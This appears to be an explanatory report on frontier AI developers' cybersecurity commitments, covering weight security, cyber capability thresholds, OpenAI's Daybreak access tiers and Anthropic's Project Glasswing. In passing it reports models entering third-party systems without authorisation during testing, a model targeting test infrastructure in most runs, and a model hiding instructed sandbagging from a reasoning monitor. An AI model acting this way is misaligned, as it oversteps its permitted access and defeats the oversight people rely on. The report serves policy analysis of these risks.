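# Cybersecurity commitments of frontier AI developers: access, model security and deployment monitoring

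## What these commitments cover and how the parts depend on each other

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish cybersecurity commitments. These cover who may use a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, how the company protects the model from theft and monitors for misuse, and what it shares with governments. Some of these commitments are required by law or contract, but many of the others are public promises that the company can change on its own.

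A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability available. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), which companies signed in May 2024, define frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the threshold rises with every major release.

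A developer has to protect the files that hold its model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies these files and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most customers have no access to the weights and instead use an application programming interface (API), through which their software sends prompts to the developer's servers and receives answers. This lets the developer inspect, block or record the prompts and answers.

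The hard cases on that route are dual-use requests, which could serve defence or attack. In the overview of its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists ransomware development among the uses with little or no legitimate defensive purpose and treats vulnerability discovery as high-risk but dual-use. A defender who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may type the same request. Developers train the model to decline some requests and add classifiers, smaller automated systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so for a wide range of harmful tasks.

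### Two aims under one word

Developers use "cybersecurity" to mean both preventing attackers from using a model to break into other people's systems and protecting the model itself from theft. Both meanings appear in the pledge that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems for cybersecurity risks and, separately, to invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights.

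Protecting a model from theft and preventing its misuse require different evidence. Testing how well a model can attack a network doesn't show whether an intruder could steal its weights. Customers could still misuse the product even if an audit found no problems in the developer's own network. A long policy chapter headed "cybersecurity" may cover only staff passwords and encryption.

Cybersecurity commitments can also cover preventing a developer's own models from hacking systems unintentionally, a concern that became prominent in 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies agreed at the White House on 29 September to ensure, among other things, that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments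 and entered third-party systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. These cases involved no malicious customer or thief, so vetting users or securing the model weights would not have helped.

### From pledges to frameworks

In the 2023 pledge, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test models before release, partly through independent experts, to share information about attempts to get round safeguards, and to protect model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as a bridge to government action. Late in 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks,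 documents that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In the Seoul commitments, sixteen companies then undertook to publish such a framework before the next summit, to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The research organisation METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Its list includes all of the sixteen original signatories except IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

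METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the most convenient map of what those twelve contain.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 | none |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
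| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Elicitation, the rarest element, means trying hard to bring out everything a model can do by removing its tendency to refuse, giving it tools and training it further on the task. It matters because developers use testing to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. If testers don't try hard enough, a model that has reached the threshold can appear to be below it, and the developer won't apply the stronger safeguards. METR warns that evaluations without dedicated elicitation may significantly underestimate a model.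 In the framework METR quotes, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users will later get the model to do.

METR's counts show only whether a developer addresses a topic, so a thin entry counts as much as a detailed one. NVIDIA qualifies under weight security by committing to restrict access at first to essential personnel and to have rigorous protocols in place. Anthropic's entry, from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, named the kinds of attacker its defences had to withstand and called for independent experts to test those defences by trying to break in. Meta committed to protect its most dangerous models only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". For cyber misuse, xAI relied on its models' basic refusals because outside assessments had placed the models below a human professional.

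METR's comparison is also partly out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy version that METR had examined with version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. With version 3.0, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, so that count no longer holds for Anthropic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the think tank GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken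 their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, but that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who decides.

### Where a commitment stands, and how hard it binds

Safety frameworks vary in legal standing. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Anthropic meets that requirement with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025. Anthropic said in July 2026 that the voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyber offence comes under the compliance framework, so someone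 who read only the better-known voluntary policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no formal assessment of cyber risk.

System cards are reports that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, test results and known limits. They contain few commitments about the future, but they are useful as evidence when judging these policies. A reader can compare a card with the developer's framework to see whether the developer ran the tests it had said it would run.

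Access programmes and data terms work differently because a second party has agreed to them. A security firm that wants a less restricted model accepts conditions, which may include identity checks and legal attestations, and loses access if it breaks them. Those conditions mostly bind the user, while data terms also bind the developer. For example, Anthropic's terms of service treat customer content as confidential. Because this commitment is contractual, a business customer is better able to enforce it than the public is to enforce a commitment made in a blog post.

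Accords between companies and governments are less binding than they look. The 2023 pledge contains no penalty and no procedure for checking compliance. The September 2026 accord is more specific, providing for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. But it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Mascellino reported that Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms in part as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. Only statutes bind a developer that no longer wants to comply, and their effect depends heavily on who enforces them.

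### OpenAI's action plan

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, a plan with five pillars that touches on almost everything a cybersecurity policy has to address.

Access for defenders comes first. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted users more capable and more permissive models for defensive work, in tiers that require stricter checks for more powerful models. OpenAI planned to extend the programme to federal, state and local government, and to give priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of others, beginning with the financial sector. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities often cannot operate such models themselves, so OpenAI planned to reach them through intermediaries such as managed security providers. It also planned to extend access to allied countries over time.

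The coordination pillar covers what governments and developers tell each other. OpenAI wants a shared view of the threat, faster exchange of intelligence about attackers, and a real-time hub led by government. It also favours faster sharing of abuse patterns between rival laboratories, for example through the Frontier Model Forum.

The plan's section on security around frontier capabilities deals with theft. It covers leaks of model weights and related know-how, and distillation, in which someone copies some of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, without stealing the weights. OpenAI lists tighter access controls, separation of sensitive environments, supply-chain checks and outside stress tests as safeguards, and says a compromised employee should be taken as seriously as an external break-in.

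The fourth pillar, on visibility and control in deployment, is the most concrete. Ordinary users get a model that declines certain requests and has classifiers around it. Users with greater privileges must accept identity verification, security commitments, abuse reporting and monitoring. Besides real-time checks, OpenAI runs slower analysis of past activity and compares it with intelligence about known attackers. If the risk rises, OpenAI can block more, cut quotas, require a new login, move an account down a tier or remove it. The company addresses privacy in one clause, promising to preserve it "where appropriate" while keeping misuse detectable.

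The last part of the plan is help for ordinary users, who by OpenAI's count send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. The company promised better account security, along with guidance for households and small businesses.

The wording shows which parts are commitments. The plans for access are definite, and some are dated to "the coming days". The language on coordination is mostly "want" and "can", and the government would have to carry out the central proposal. The security pillar describes work in progress but names no standard an outsider could test it against.

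OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration", which means equipping trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt while keeping the ability to intervene. It argues that unrestricted release would give attackers powerful tools to exploit ageing systems, inconsistent patching and flawed open-source components. It also argues against limiting the tools to a small group of approved partners, because attackers will not wait. Criminals already get useful help from mid-tier models, in OpenAI's view, and the strongest capabilities will almost certainly spread beyond a few American laboratories. On these premises, such tight limits would deprive most defenders of their best tools and do little to hinder attackers.

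OpenAI's argument for broad access depends on how quickly defenders turn access into repairs. By its own description, some organisations cannot install the patches they already have, and they would gain little from a longer list of flaws. The plan contains no figures on repair. OpenAI does not address a better argument for limiting access to a small group. When a handful of organisations maintain software that everyone runs, a few early fixes protect many people, so even a short head start is worth having. Anthropic took roughly this approach with Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model only to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasted the two companies on this point. They differ in how widely they offer access, but both vet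 the users who get the less restricted tools. OpenAI also sells access to its models, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer wider access.

### One request through every layer

Suppose a water utility hires a security firm to test its defences. One of the firm's testers asks a frontier model, through the API, to find a flaw in the utility's remote-access software and write a working exploit that proves the flaw is real.

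A developer applies stricter controls to a cyber-related request if it decided months earlier, based on its tests, that the model had crossed a cyber threshold. If those tests underestimated what the model can do, the request goes through like any other.

Suppose the tests were sound. On an ordinary account, the model may decline to write the exploit, or a classifier may block it. Either response is defensible because the developer knows little about the person asking. The tester's firm therefore applies for a higher access tier, proving its identity, describing its work and signing the conditions. The same request now produces an exploit because the developer has deliberately relaxed the filter for this customer. To protect against misuse, the developer now relies on having vetted the firm correctly and on noticing if that judgement was wrong.

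These controls operate only on the developer's servers. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without an account, classifiers or the developer's logging. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure, and Magic, a developer of coding models, acknowledges this in its own policy. A thief can also retrain the model to remove refusals that remain even for the best-vetted customers. The access tiers are therefore only about as effective as the security around the weights, which developers and outside analysts grade by the strength of attacker it would stop. Distillation weakens the tiers more slowly, because a dishonest customer can use the model's answers to train another model that has no tiers.

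If a criminal steals the tester's login and makes the same kind of request, for a flaw and an exploit in remote-access software, no classifier could be expected to tell the two users apart. The difference shows only in how the account is used over time. In the first week it is used on software that the water utility runs. By the third it is being used on the systems of companies that never hired the firm, while the tester is asleep, with techniques that match those of a known criminal group. To notice this, the developer has to look across many sessions and sometimes across accounts. Anthropic describes investigations of this kind, in which its staff correlate patterns of use with outside data about threats.

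Such an investigation needs records. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. The developer then cannot compare a customer's third week of use with its first, unless it has kept some reduced trace or persuaded the customer to do the monitoring. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, listed vetting, monitoring and log retention together among the controls that might justify giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards. A customer that asks for both the most permissive model and no records is asking the developer to give up the filter as well as the evidence it would need to investigate.

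If the records exist and someone reads them in time, the developer can move the account down a tier or close it. Without them, the developer still has a contractual right to withdraw access but doesn't know when to use it. Closing the account may not stop the attacker. OpenAI observes that attackers already spread their work over several models, accounts and platforms, so an attacker banned by one company can continue with another unless the first company has shared what it saw.

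## Deciding when a model needs stricter controls

The cyber thresholds that trigger stricter controls are broadly worded, so much depends on the judgement of the people who run the tests.

### The published thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. High covers capabilities that, in the general definition METR quotes, "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". For cyber, that means a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks. It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying a High model and apply suitable security controls while developing it.

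OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach Critical. It can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Or it can plan a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish when a person has given it only a broad goal. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences against attack. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. It may still release a Critical model if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

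Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has a single cyber threshold, Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by giving attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model, Google has to prepare a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body has to accept it. Google also recommends security slightly above the second of five levels on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. A lower "alert threshold" is meant to give warning before a model reaches the full threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the full one, according to the Google model card excerpted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies.

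Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold because cyber offence falls under the company's compliance framework. The voluntary policy can be precise about other capabilities, and one of its tests for automated AI research is whether progress has doubled in speed. But Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

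Other developers' frameworks are looser still, or depend on what rivals have released. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, Microsoft grades offensive cyber ability as low, medium, high or critical, using qualitative descriptions because it wants flexibility. Amazon applies safeguards once a model crosses its "critical capability threshold" for offensive cyber operations. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that could end in catastrophe, and commits to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. A model becomes less likely to meet that test when a competitor releases an equally capable one. Similarly, Google can treat weak safeguards on a comparable public model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Each company can then point to the others, so standards may slip even if no one decides to lower them.

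### How developers measure hacking ability

The oldest common method is the capture-the-flag task, in which testers hide a secret string in a system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. OpenAI used an internal set of these tasks, along with a benchmark called CVE-Bench, to judge whether models had reached High. It retired both in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because they had become saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

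Exploit-development tests start from a flaw that is already public. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description, the patch that fixed it and five attempts to exploit it. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A flaw counts as fully exploited if any attempt reaches that last stage. Otherwise, the score is the percentage of the 16 signs reached in at least one of the five attempts. Astra averaged 100% across the 41 flaws, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

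That score probably overstates what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that set, Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days.

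The May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find 183 confirmed flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reported a score of 88.2% for Google's model. The score may not be comparable with OpenAI's results, because the benchmark later gained Linux tasks and OpenAI replaced part of the public grader after finding that it misjudged some answers.

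Several other tests compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the first two in the table. The security company Irregular ran the rest and described them in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs function without their source code, in four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software of the kind that confines AI agents | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
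| FrontierCyber | Attack current software and devices with no planted flaw | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry a multi-stage attack through from start to finish | 59% average | 27% average |
| Atomic Challenges: simulated networks | Complete short attack tasks on a test network | 100% average | 94% average |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion | Avoid detection | 52% average | 51% average |

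The gains are uneven. The success rate on FrontierCyber's hard tasks rose from 17% to 39%, but Astra barely improved at avoiding detection, which matters to a real intruder. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" tasks. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's own specialists got further with Astra. They gave it the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, then supervised for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. This build lacked some of the public version's defences, so the specialists asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user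 account and gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

These tests come closest to the wording of the Critical threshold, and OpenAI relied on them in its decision. But the published evidence covers one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI could have read the definition strictly and waited for more evidence, but it classified Astra cautiously. Irregular's results alone would not have required that classification.

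### Astra from warning to release

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it still rated its models at that level when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official saying the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay to Astra's release.

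Several overlapping restrictions followed, though they are often called a pause, and not all of them came from the threshold. Before the announcement, OpenAI agents running the exploit benchmark ExploitGym had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but after the incident OpenAI stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

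After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI added a narrower rule that halted only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was also on hold, while smaller runs continued.

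The delayed run restarted on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the larger runs that the company had held back as work on future versions of Astra, so their delay is little guide to how long the released model was held up. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cyber work.

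OpenAI spent those weeks testing further, tightening internal security and strengthening safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. One test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard exploit tasks and leaving the surrounding infrastructure open to attack. With production safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted that infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a later correction to the system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

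The Critical threshold changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but it did not keep the model off the market. Critical is the highest cyber level in the published framework, so there is no further level to separate Astra from a much stronger successor. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to better reflect future models. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, signatories should define at least one risk tier that a model has not yet reached.

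### Designation instead of a threshold

Anthropic can also apply stricter controls without relying on a published cyber threshold. *Covered Models*, a company help page, states that Anthropic "may designate" a model whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Examples of such capabilities include cybersecurity, software engineering, scientific reasoning and work as an autonomous agent. Designated models are subject to special rules on access and on keeping usage data.

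By 9 November 2026 the list had six models. Anthropic designated Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the 5.1 versions of both on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. Only approved partners can use the Mythos models, while the Fable models are generally available. Anthropic therefore designates models that it sees as an elevated risk, whether or not it restricts who can use them.

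The page refers to "capability thresholds" without naming one, so customers can't predict whether the next model will qualify, and outsiders have no test to show that Anthropic failed to designate a model it should have. Leaving the thresholds unspecified also lets Anthropic act on a worrying combination of abilities that no benchmark measures, without having to argue over whether a model meets every word of a definition.

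OpenAI's approach also leaves room for discretion, since the definition contains no scores and OpenAI's experts decide what counts as "hardened" or "many". But the definition was public before Astra existed, so outsiders can compare the browser and operating-system results with it and argue that OpenAI moved too early or too late. A policy can combine the two approaches by publishing a threshold at which the developer must act, while also allowing the developer to designate a model for stricter controls sooner.

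### Where the decision can go wrong

Tests quickly become too easy for new models. OpenAI first reported SRE-Bench in Astra's system card, and Astra nearly completed it. A saturated test can still show that a model is at least as capable as the test requires, but not how much more capable it is. Harder tests take longer and need specialists, so they are difficult to repeat for every new version.

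Low scores can also mislead. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may look incapable when it is only declining. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes on one biology test, Astra's score rose from about 63% to 90%, above the 80% expert baseline. A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The result shows that Astra can hide sandbagging when instructed to, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. It still weakens any future claim that a model is safe because it scored badly.

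Developers have good reason to act when they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did in August. Waiting for proof would have left Astra under weaker controls while specialists spent weeks using it to attack browsers. But the phrase specifies no probability, so two careful teams could disagree about whether it applies to the same results. The trigger also works only if developers fully elicit a model's capabilities, which several of the frameworks in METR's comparison don't commit them to doing.

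The decision to release is even harder to check from outside. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, using a safeguards report. OpenAI publishes only a summary of that report because the full version could help attackers. Google also judges its own models. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to define thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets them decide what those thresholds are. Astra shows that a company can grade itself strictly and accept a delay, but it gives less reason to expect the same when the evidence is ambiguous and a competitor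 is about to launch.

Many decisions about stricter controls come after a company has started using the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches the cyber threshold needs deployment safeguards only for external release. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough against misuse by its own staff, but those measures do not address a model that attacks other systems without being asked.

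OpenAI's Critical level covers internal work, but the Hugging Face incident happened before the company had placed any model at that level. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored all the internal runs in which models used tools. To close this gap, a drafter should require a capability assessment before staff get broad access to a model, and repeat it as training continues. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this use is safe. They designed the report to satisfy Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code, all of which address the risks of internal use.

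## Deciding who may use the strongest cyber capabilities

A developer that puts a model under stricter controls must decide who may use the abilities it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI uses tiered access, in which defenders apply and the model refuses fewer of their requests as they pass stricter checks. Anthropic began with restricted release, offering its strongest model only to organisations it had chosen. Both are forms of differential access, policy researchers' term for giving defenders powerful tools earlier than attackers or with fewer limits. The two companies' arrangements have grown more alike since June 2026, but a small security firm would still fare very differently with each.

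### Trusted Access for Cyber, from pilot to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. Restrictions on such requests had hindered defenders, so OpenAI decided to assess the user as well as the request. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

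A specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came next. According to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*, customers already in the programme could seek access by further proving that they were legitimate defenders. OpenAI limited the model's use on third-party platforms and under zero-data-retention arrangements, where it could see less about who was using the model and why.

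By 7 May OpenAI offered three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences with a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Asked for a working exploit, the ordinary model declined and offered a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do so and tested it on a vulnerable service. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

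In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme as Daybreak, with a Blue tier for general-purpose models and a Red tier for specialised ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI measured the problem with a set of requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them on an ordinary account and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

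Blue access removes the system-level filters around Sol. Doing so raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so Sol's own training must have been stopping nearly all these requests. Blue does little for a team that needs advanced offensive testing, though it may help a great deal with everyday defensive work, which these requests don't cover. The completion rate also measures only whether a model complies, so a criminal with a stolen Red login would value the 95% as much as a defender does.

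At that stage, the permissive model was not clearly stronger. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but Sol did better at finding and reporting flaws, and on ExploitBench with the standard 300-turn limit. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, is both more permissive and more capable. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that it beats Astra at most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, so a vetting mistake could now do more harm than it could in May.

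OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers and added identity and account-security requirements. The model has to check in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI trained it partly in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, to teach it to leave alone any system the customer has put off limits.

### What each tier now requires and allows

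| Access | Who can get it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General-purpose models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and approved organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on general-purpose models including Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
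| Daybreak Red with separate model approval | Selected Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and both versions of Astra. In its overview of the programme, OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Access to Red, the top tier, has also narrowed. In August, OpenAI described it as available to approved individuals as well as organisations, but by November individuals could no longer apply, although a few have access as an exception.

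An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The applicant must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message, and register at least two other ways to sign in, including a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. The key proves that its owner is present without sending a password that a fake website could capture. The applicant can start the identity check only after completing these steps, and passing it doesn't guarantee approval.

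From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using its most capable and permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security. In August it announced that all individual accounts would need hardware keys from September, and existing users had until 1 October to comply. These measures protect against stolen passwords and phishing, but not against an intruder who already controls the user's computer or a user who passed the identity check and intends harm.

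OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a different route for firms. The firm fills in an intake form, and Persona, an identity-verification company, contacts it to check the business. OpenAI then does its own check of whether the firm is eligible and suitable, and confirms which models, users and projects it has approved. A commercial contract alone doesn't guarantee access. Daybreak starts switched off, so an administrator has to enable it for particular staff or for an internal project. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, which puts staff logins under the firm's central control. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

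OpenAI also relies on legal attestations, in which customers formally vouch for things that OpenAI can't easily check. Under the May rules, for example, an organisation could attest that its single sign-on resisted phishing instead of enrolling each person in Advanced Account Security. A false attestation gives OpenAI a documented breach to act on, though the requirement won't deter a determined liar.

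The limits at the top tier depend mostly on permission. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids compromising a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as dual-use work that is malicious, unauthorised or beyond the authorisation given. Customers may not resell access or pass it on to outsiders. In May, OpenAI had listed activities its safeguards would still block under trusted access, including credential theft, deploying malware and staying hidden in a system.

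One of OpenAI's demonstrations from August makes it harder to tell which techniques it allows. The request is for a macOS program that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, some of which keep a user logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and Sol with Blue access declined. A hired tester or a thief might need such a tool, and there is no mention of permission in the request, so OpenAI has to rely on what it knows about the customer and what it sees the customer do later. Some blocks remain even for Red users, but OpenAI describes them in general terms, so a firm can't tell in advance exactly which authorised jobs the model will refuse.

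### Project Glasswing and the split between Fable and Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing and did not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

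Anthropic greatly relaxed its controls on these partners. *Project Glasswing*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card, reports that classifiers monitor the partners' use for misuse but don't block requests. The main barrier to misuse is therefore Anthropic's choice of partners. Defenders avoid the refusals that OpenAI's customers complained about, but the classifiers wouldn't block an intruder inside a partner's network either.

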